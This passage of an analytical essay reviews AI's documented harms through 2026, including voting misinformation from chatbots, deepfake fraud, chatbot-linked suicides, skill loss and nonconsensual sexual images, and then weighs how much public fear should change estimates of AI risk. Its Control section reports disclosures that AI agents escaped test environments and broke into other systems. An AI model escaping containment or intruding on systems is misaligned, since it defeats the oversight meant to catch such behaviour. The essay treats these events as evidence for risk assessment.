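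A survey of workers also suggests that few have lost jobs to AI so far. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned last summer. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. If 3 per cent holds for the whole workforce, that is around 5 million people in three and a half years. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for a small share. But workers may not know why they lost a job, and this kind of survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised.

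Safeguards probably did little to limit AI's effect on jobs. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in their 2023 contract, but few other workers have anything similar. A more likely reason for the limited effect is that employers took time to adopt the technology. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI enough for researchers to detect an effect on graduates.

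### Elections

Before the 2024 elections, many officials and journalists expected fake videos and recordings to deceive voters on a large scale. That January, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

No flood of effective fakes followed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) from that year's elections. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Both counts leave out any fake convincing enough to go undetected, but one that swung a national election would probably have attracted attention.

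Safeguards may have prevented some of the feared harm. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But other image generators had weaker rules, and anyone determined to make a fake could have used one of those.

Chatbots have also given voters wrong answers when nobody was trying to deceive them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on tests of seven chatbots carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required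 step.

Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Claude's registration deadlines for one Michigan district were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) puts the project's total so far at 151,872 answers and reports significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

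Other tests from 2026 give different error rates, mainly because they used different questions and counted different faults. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, and *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Some errors came from websites that had apparently used AI to produce their information.

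Chatbots also made many such mistakes in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in which Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time and three other models more than 60 per cent of the time. Fortune (2024) reports that four of five chatbots wrongly said Nevadans couldn't register to vote in the last weeks before the election, although the state allows registration on election day. Nevada's secretary of state said the answers scared him. Election officials therefore anticipated this problem, though most of the public argument was about deepfakes. Nobody has counted how many people failed to vote because of a chatbot, and it is too soon for careful studies of last month's midterms.

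Persuasion by chatbots could still change this conclusion. David Rand, a Cornell professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks chatbots persuade people by making factual claims and explaining them clearly. In an experiment he and colleagues ran before the 2024 presidential election, talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Political advertisements usually achieve less, but the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and most voters may not want to.

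### Fraud

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. People who feared this kind of fraud were right that it would happen, but how much money criminals steal this way is still an open question.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. Some used fake videos of celebrities and executives, but criminals also used AI to write thousands of different conversations. Victims lost just over $5 million to the category of scams that includes calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, which people perhaps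 find most frightening.

AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly double the $20,700 average for all complaints, partly because a larger share of them were investment scams. These scams cause large losses with or without AI, and they made up 19 per cent of the AI complaints but only 7 per cent of the total. Within investment scams, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI, roughly 22 per cent more than the overall average of $119,000.

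The FBI's figure is almost certainly too low. According to a statement quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the bureau identifies these cases from victims' own statements and keywords in their complaints, so it misses anyone who never realized that AI was involved. Many cases also go unreported. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that victims reported only 13 per cent of scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, and that scams cost individuals $68 billion in 2025. Victims said 12 per cent of scams involved AI or a deepfake. If those scams were as costly as the others, they cost about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure.

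The Consumer Federation of America reached a similar result with a different method. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. But Gallup found that victims were much more likely to report large losses than small ones, so unreported scams probably involve smaller losses on average. If so, a multiplier based on the number of unreported scams would overstate the total losses.

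Criminals were stealing billions through investment scams before they had AI tools, so even a perfect count of AI scams wouldn't show how much harm AI had added. The FBI did not record AI as a separate category in 2023 or 2024, so there is also no trend to examine. Some safeguards seem to work. The FBI says an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, though not all of those scams used AI.

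### Chatbots and their users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company, which agreed in January 2026 to settle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, while OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Settlements and untested allegations don't prove that a chatbot caused a death, but the published conversations strongly suggest that chatbots made things worse in at least some cases.

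In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ChatGPT could have harmed or helped these people, but the figures don't measure how often it did either. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful.

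Clinical evidence on chatbots and mental health is limited and mixed. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by strengthening their delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so many cases probably went unrecorded. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may have used it more. But in another four-week trial, of 210 adults with mental health problems, depression fell more among those who used a chatbot designed for therapy than among those on a waiting list. Staff supervised that chatbot closely, which nobody does for the chatbots most people use.

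After the lawsuits, OpenAI added parental controls and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI also said that an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. That figure measures the model's answers, and it would take independent data on users' health to show whether the changes have saved lives.

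### Skills

Experiments have found that people learn less from their work when they let AI do it. In a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students, some practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT over four sessions. Their practice scores were 48 per cent higher than those of students without AI, but they scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

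A 2026 study from Anthropic found a similar pattern in adults. Fifty-two programmers learned an unfamiliar software tool, half of them with AI help. Those with help did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored higher than those who had it write the code.

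Both experiments measured learning something new. There is weaker evidence for the fear that people will lose skills they already have. At four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection system. A few months later, they found them in 22 per cent of colonoscopies done without the system. If relying on AI caused the drop, patients were harmed. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the system, so some other change in the clinics or the patients may explain the drop.

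AI can also help people learn. In an experiment with 194 Harvard physics students, those who used a carefully designed AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a well-taught class, and in less time. Good design is therefore the main safeguard, and the Turkish results suggest that it can remove most of the harm. All of these studies lasted months at most, so they can't show whether someone who uses AI from the age of 12 will reason worse at 30.

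### Control

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems, Reuters reported in December. People fear this kind of event, but no AI system is known to have stayed beyond human control or killed anyone by escaping.

Counting this as a false alarm would be a mistake. Companies run such tests partly to find dangerous behaviour before it can do much damage, so their precautions may be part of the reason there was little harm. The escapes also show that some precautions failed. Outsiders mostly depend on the companies to say what happened, as the neighbours of chemical plants once did, and no count would include an incident that a company never noticed or disclosed.

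### Sexual images made without consent

A 2019 survey by the company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and nearly all of these showed women who had not consented. Few people would have named fake nude photographs as their main fear about AI, and the public argument over deepfakes was mostly about politicians.

Simple apps have let schoolchildren make fake nude images of their classmates. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, asked it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature after governments threatened to act. An American law passed in 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48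 hours of a complaint, but other people can see them before they are removed.

The general public mostly missed this harm, although researchers and victims had warned about it for years. People who feared deepfakes only because of elections were worried about the wrong use of them.

### Slow and catastrophic harms

Four years is too short a time to judge harms that develop slowly. Someone assessing the harm from cigarettes four years after machines made them cheap would have found some fires and hardly any lung cancer. If employers hire fewer young programmers now, a shortage of experienced ones might not appear until the 2030s. Any effect of chatbots on how children learn to think or make friends could take just as long to appear.

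A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing one each year, there would still be a 66 per cent chance of none in four years. For a type of nuclear disaster that had not happened in 57 years, the earlier calculation capped the yearly chance at about 5 per cent. After only four years without an AI catastrophe, the same calculation gives a cap of about 53 per cent.

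Even that calculation gives too much weight to the years without a catastrophe, because it assumes that the danger is the same every year. The AI systems of 2023 could not do most of what the systems of 2026 can, and they had far less access to other computers. If only a much more capable system could cause a catastrophe, the years before such a system exists provide almost no evidence of how dangerous it would be.

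## How much should public anxiety change an estimate of AI risk?

AI's record is too short to show whether most of these fears are justified, so people on both sides argue from older technologies. The most common argument of this kind is that people were wrong to fear coffee, trains and electricity, so the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

Its best-known supporter is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta. According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said people had once expected electricity to kill everyone and thought nobody could breathe on a train going faster than 50 kilometres an hour. He called such fears "knee-jerk reactions" and praised Pessimists Archive for its newspaper clippings. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's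 blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

### The coffee argument, one premise at a time

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People feared coffee, trains, electricity and many other new things.
2. Those fears were wrong.
3. These cases are typical of what happens when people fear something new.
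4. AI belongs in the same group, and nothing else we know about it matters much.

The first premise has some bad examples. The king, not the public, feared English coffeehouses, and the warning about suffocating on fast trains may be a legend. But people have feared many new technologies, so better examples could replace these.

The second premise is only partly true. algon33 replies that coffeehouses did breed revolutionaries and that machines did put textile workers out of work. Another of LeCun's comparisons has the same problem. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says the printing press helped people spread misinformation but brought overwhelming benefits. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, complained in the 1470s that cheap printed books were teaching girls to sin and that printers were ruining writers like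 him. Printing did eventually end most copying by hand, so he was right to fear for his trade, even though nearly everybody now thinks printing was worth it.

Transformer predicts from such cases that opponents of AI will fail to stop it. That may be right, but whether their fears are justified is a separate question. The handloom weavers, for example, didn't stop the power loom and lost their livelihoods.

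The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the third premise in 2024. He pointed out that people have also feared things that then happened, so one mistaken fear can't show whether the fear of AI is mistaken too. He looked for a more sensible argument behind the coffee example and found little. The example proves only that people can be wrong, which refutes someone who is certain that AI is dangerous but nobody else. It might also remind us of many other panics, but people ignored the dangers of tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has shown whether false alarms or ignored dangers are more common. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, so finding one is hardly evidence.

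Alexander admitted that people who worry about AI make the same mistake. They like to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superhuman AI is possible.

Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't make public fear a reason to worry less. In the earlier hypothetical example with 100 technologies, most fears were false alarms, yet feared technologies were still more likely to be harmful than the others. Fear would be reassuring only if people feared a larger share of harmless technologies than of harmful ones. A long list of false alarms can't show that without a count of the harmful technologies people feared and those they didn't.

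### Do people overestimate new dangers in general?

The argument would be better if it relied on the claim that people generally overestimate new dangers, instead of on anecdotes. LeCun suggests something like this when he talks about a "natural fear of new technology". If he is right, we should discount any new fear, whether or not AI resembles coffee or other things people once feared.

Only an unbiased sample of technologies could show how well public fear predicts harm. A researcher would have to draw the technologies from a list compiled for another purpose, such as patent classes, then find out what harm people at the time feared from each one, how severe they expected it to be and when they expected it. Someone who hadn't seen those fears would then judge the harm that followed. Nobody seems to have done this. In a study of 41 causes of death, people overestimated deaths from rare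 causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so discounting every fear would have made many of their estimates worse.

Public fears could still be useful evidence even if people habitually exaggerated. If people always expected ten times as many deaths as occurred, they would still rank technologies perfectly by how deadly they are, and we could correct their estimates by dividing by ten. To dismiss their fears altogether, we would need to know that people can't tell harmful technologies from harmless ones.

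Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a longer sceptical case about fears that technology will destroy civilization. It dates the first popular version to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mostly from the air. Later generations expected nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming to destroy civilization, and none has so far.

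These cases are a better comparison than coffee for the fear that AI will kill everyone, but several aren't simply failed predictions. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War. The war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans by Palladium's estimate, though mostly with guns and shells. Rich countries cleaned up much of their pollution by making industry filter its smoke and treat its waste, which prevented some of the predicted harm. There has been no large nuclear war, so forecasts of its effects are untested.

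Palladium also concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves separate judgement. This concession is important because a taste for stories about the end of the world might explain why so many people believe a prediction, even if the prediction is true.

### Which technologies should we compare AI with?

The coffee argument puts AI in the class of all new technologies. Critics object that this class is too mixed to predict anything, since it includes both insulin pumps and nerve gas. Defenders can reply that a broad class offers more cases, and that "new technology usually turns out well" is a sensible starting point for anyone who knows nothing else about an invention. But we know other things about AI, including that its developers are trying to build systems that can do most of what people can. The extra cases don't help much if few of them share the feature that worries people.

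Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he combined the numbers.

One of Freitas-Groff's classes is the arrival of an unusually intelligent species. The same extinctions give different estimates for this class, depending on which species are included in the average. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, which would suggest a starting estimate of 50 per cent if AI would be to us as humans were to them. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average is about 6 per cent across all eight species, and 0.1 per cent across 450 species of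 primate.

The class closest to the coffee argument is past inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, but Freitas-Groff estimates the risk from a new one at 0.6 to 6.3 per cent because his formula starts from an average extinction risk of one half, before counting any inventions. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). This gives 6.25 per cent after seven inventions and 0.6 per cent after 81, roughly matching the two ends of his range.

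Another common formula starts by treating every possible rate of extinction as equally likely. After *n* inventions without an extinction, it puts the risk from the next one at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 11 per cent after seven inventions and 1.2 per cent after 81. Estimates based on the same history can therefore differ by a factor of 18, depending on how finely somebody divides up past inventions and what they assume at the start.

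Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. The defence is fair, and he also calls the work rough and warns against treating it as final. But his range mostly reflects disagreement about what AI is like.

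Technologies that people dreaded have caused different amounts of harm. Fallout from bomb tests probably killed thousands of people, nuclear power killed far fewer than its opponents expected, and gene splicing has caused no known epidemic. If someone bases an estimate of AI risk on these technologies because people dread AI too, the estimate already takes that dread into account, and treating it as a further sign of danger would count it twice.

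Technologies whose makers also warned about them seem a more promising comparison for AI. Transformer points out that some of the direst warnings about AI come from the companies developing it. The makers of leaded petrol and PFAS, by contrast, played down the dangers. Leading researchers called for a pause in gene splicing in 1974, and some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb warned about the consequences. Gene splicing did much less harm than people feared, while nuclear weapons killed well over 100,000 people in 1945. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often serious harm follows such warnings.

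AI company heads who warn about their products may also have different motives from the biologists who paused their own experiments, who had nothing to sell. LeCun told Axios to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. A warning that a product could end the world might be partly an advertisement. LeCun has a stake too, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's AI.

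### Working out how much fear should count

Whichever class supplies the starting estimate, the likelihood ratio determines how much public fear should change it. The numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new technologies, 100 (10 per cent) do serious harm. The public is alarmed by 60 per cent of the harmful technologies and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Alarm is three times as common among the harmful technologies, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In total, 240 technologies cause alarm, of which 60 are harmful and 180 are harmless. Knowing that a technology alarms the public therefore raises the estimated chance that it will do serious harm from 10 to 25 per cent.

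The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or one chance in four.

Now suppose people are more easily frightened. They still notice 60 per cent of the real dangers, but half of the harmless technologies, 450 in all, also alarm them. Only 60 of the 510 alarms are correct, so alarm raises the estimated chance of harm from 10 per cent to about 12. The likelihood ratio has dropped to 1.2, which makes public fear nearly useless as evidence.

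Fear would be reassuring only if people were alarmed by more than 60 per cent of the harmless technologies. In one case in the table, they are alarmed by 80 per cent.

| Chance of serious harm before counting public alarm | 80% of harmless technologies cause alarm (ratio 0.75) | 50% cause alarm (ratio 1.2) | 20% cause alarm (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 12% | 25% |
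| 40% | 33% | 44% | 67% |

With a ratio of 3, the result could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 67 per cent, depending on the starting estimate.

Real data don't determine the likelihood ratio unless we assume a base rate. In Mazur's collection of old health warnings, 18 of 31 proved true. That share corresponds to the result of the calculation above, so we have to work backwards from it to find the ratio. The odds that a warning was true were 18 to 13, or about 1.4 to 1. If 10 per cent of the suspected hazards that could have caused a warning were really dangerous, the likelihood ratio was about 12, but if 40 per cent were, it was only about 2. At 58 per cent, the ratio was 1, and the warnings were worthless as evidence.

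The small sample adds uncertainty. Across the confidence interval for Mazur's 58 per cent, the ratio ranges from about 6 to 26 if the base rate is 10 per cent, and from about 1 to 4 if it is 40 per cent. The ratio could also be different for public fear, because the warnings were news stories, many of them from scientists.

The six harmful technologies examined earlier are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. People feared three of them early, but the true share of harmful technologies feared early could be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. If 20 per cent of harmless technologies cause alarm, which is again an invented figure, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4. Public fear would be mildly reassuring at the low end and a fairly serious warning at the high end.

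The ratio also depends on what counts as alarm. Almost every well-known technology has prompted some angry letters and worried newspaper articles, so these are very weak evidence of danger. A national poll in which 52 per cent of people are mainly concerned is less common. To use that result properly, we would need to know how often people would have answered similarly about earlier technologies, such as asbestos in 1935 or microwave ovens in 1975, but nobody asked them the same question then.

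A likelihood ratio slightly above 1 seems the most reasonable guess. People tend to notice technologies that injure somebody suddenly and visibly, which should make fear more common when the danger is real, but they have also feared many technologies that did little harm. With a ratio between 1 and 2, public fear would raise a 10 per cent estimate to at most about 18 per cent.

### Why a million worried people aren't a million signs

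Public concern has little effect on the estimate of AI risk. That may seem wrong if 52 per cent of American adults, or well over 100 million people, are mainly concerned about AI.

A hundred worried people would greatly raise an estimate of risk if each had reached their view independently. Suppose a person is 1.1 times as likely to worry about a technology if it is dangerous as if it is safe. The likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply, so a hundred such people would have a combined ratio of nearly 14,000. That would raise a 10 per cent chance of harm to 99.9 per cent. But we can't prove that a technology is dangerous by finding a hundred people who worry about it, so their opinions can't be independent.

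Even weakly correlated errors limit how much accuracy a crowd gains from adding people. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average estimate is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million people are about as accurate as ten independent people, and adding another million makes almost no difference.

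People share errors about AI because they watch the same films and read the same headlines. LeCun told Axios, without giving figures, that a small proportion of high school students are "kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If their fear came from what they read, it is not additional evidence that AI will cause extinction.

Much of what people read came originally from experts, so counting both expert warnings and public alarm can count the same evidence twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and public alarm has a ratio of 3. The warning alone raises a 10 per cent chance of harm to 31 per cent. If people become alarmed whenever experts warn them, whether or not the experts are right, their alarm adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 31 per cent. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly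 raise it to 57 per cent.

Real life is probably somewhere in between. People don't believe every expert warning, and they may be a little more likely to believe a correct one. Suppose that after an expert warning, 90 per cent of harmful technologies and 75 per cent of harmless ones alarm the public. Public alarm then multiplies the odds of harm by 1.2, which raises the estimate from 31 to 35 per cent.

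Like the public's fears, experts' warnings about AI aren't independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among colleagues who think the same. A letter signed by a thousand experts is therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent warnings, though the experts may have looked at evidence that the public hasn't seen.

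### What might the public know that experts don't?

Direct experience is the best reason to give the public's worries some extra weight. Workers at DuPont's plant were hallucinating insects before newspapers reported any problem with leaded petrol. A translator whose clients have stopped calling knows something about AI and jobs that might not appear in official statistics for a year or more. Parents may notice that a chatbot is harming their child before any researcher studies it.

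General questions about concern mix first-hand knowledge with opinions from the news. Pollsters could separate the two by asking people whether AI has affected them or somebody they know, and how. A rise in first-hand reports would be much better evidence of harm than a rise in worry, although people can still be wrong about the cause, as many parents were when they blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism. First-hand experience also can't help people judge a danger that nobody has experienced, such as a future AI system escaping human control.

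Distrust of experts who have something to sell can be sensible too. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, the assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't reassure anybody. People would have been right to ignore the asbestos companies. But distrust is only a reason to disregard the assurance. If somebody lowers their estimate of the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 5 because a company says its product is safe, then learns that the company would say so either way, they should return to 10 per cent, not raise it to 20.

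A warning from the head of an AI company is also weak evidence if that person would call the company's models dangerously powerful whether or not they were, to impress investors. LeCun advises listening to economists about jobs instead of AI executives, which is reasonable, though economists disagree among themselves.

People's values affect how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. In the German survey, the public thought large job losses would be bad, while the experts were close to neutral. The public can't be wrong about this in the way it could be wrong about a death count. For example, someone who wants to keep self-driving trucks off the road because drivers would lose their jobs isn't making a forecast that an engineer could correct.

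A government may have good reason to act on such values even if it thinks the public has the probabilities wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions based on a probability that nobody can explain. Although they are writing about forecasters, their argument applies even more strongly to a poll that shows only that people are worried. It would be more useful to know what people object to and what they would give up to avoid it.

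### Why can't ordinary harms settle the chance of extinction?

Most of this arithmetic is about "serious harm", which could mean a few thousand deaths, but some people fear that AI will kill everyone. LeCun told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", since no benefit could make up for them. He called that belief "a big jump".

Nobody knows how to use the rate of ordinary harm from new technologies to estimate the rate of extinction. Even if we knew that 20 per cent of new technologies do serious harm, we couldn't tell from that figure whether one in a hundred of those, one in a billion or none could kill everyone.

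Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate how often an asteroid impact large enough for a global catastrophe should occur, even though nobody has seen one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how frequency falls as size increases. No known law of this kind relates the frequency of AI accidents to their severity. Freitas-Groff tried fitting several distributions to AI incidents to estimate the chance that one would kill 8 billion people, and described the result as "tenuous and poor fit".

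Going from one death to 8 billion takes almost ten tenfold increases. If accidents become a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, about one fatal accident in 53,000 would kill everyone. If they become a tenth as common, about one in 8 billion would, which is 150,000 times fewer. Even if records of small accidents gave the right ratio for accidents of that size, they couldn't show that it stayed the same for larger ones. An AI system that was trying to kill people might not follow the pattern of accidents at all.

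The absence of past extinctions doesn't help much in estimating the risk. Freitas-Groff calculated how high the extinction rate per threatening invention would have to be for our survival so far to have had less than a 1 per cent chance. The answer ranged from about 5.5 to 49 per cent, depending on how he counted inventions, so the record is compatible with a rate of 3 per cent or of zero. Even this assumes that survival counts as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute.

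Past fears about coffee, comics and the year 2000 bug don't show that the chance of extinction from AI is negligible, nor do asbestos and leaded petrol show that it is substantial. The last two cases show that people can miss a serious danger for decades, but neither came close to killing everyone.

Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions can't settle it either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. So a forecaster could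 greatly exaggerate very small risks and still have an excellent record.

An essay about the same contest, *the extinction tournament*, points out that surviving until 2100 would hardly show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent had been the better forecast. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be correct would lower their confidence in the higher one only from 50 per cent to 49.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that they are still useful alongside other tools, partly because stating a number makes people accountable for their forecasts. That argument is good for forecasts about AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but weaker for extinction, because nobody could ever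 check a forecast of 3 per cent. Still, unreliable estimates aren't a reason for calm, because an estimate close to zero would be unreliable too.

More historical examples probably wouldn't lead the two sides to agree about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

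Better evidence about extinction would have to address AI itself, including whether a system could get the means to kill everyone, whether it would try, and whether people could stop it. The physicists who worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere could not have answered their question by checking how often people had been wrong about earlier explosives.
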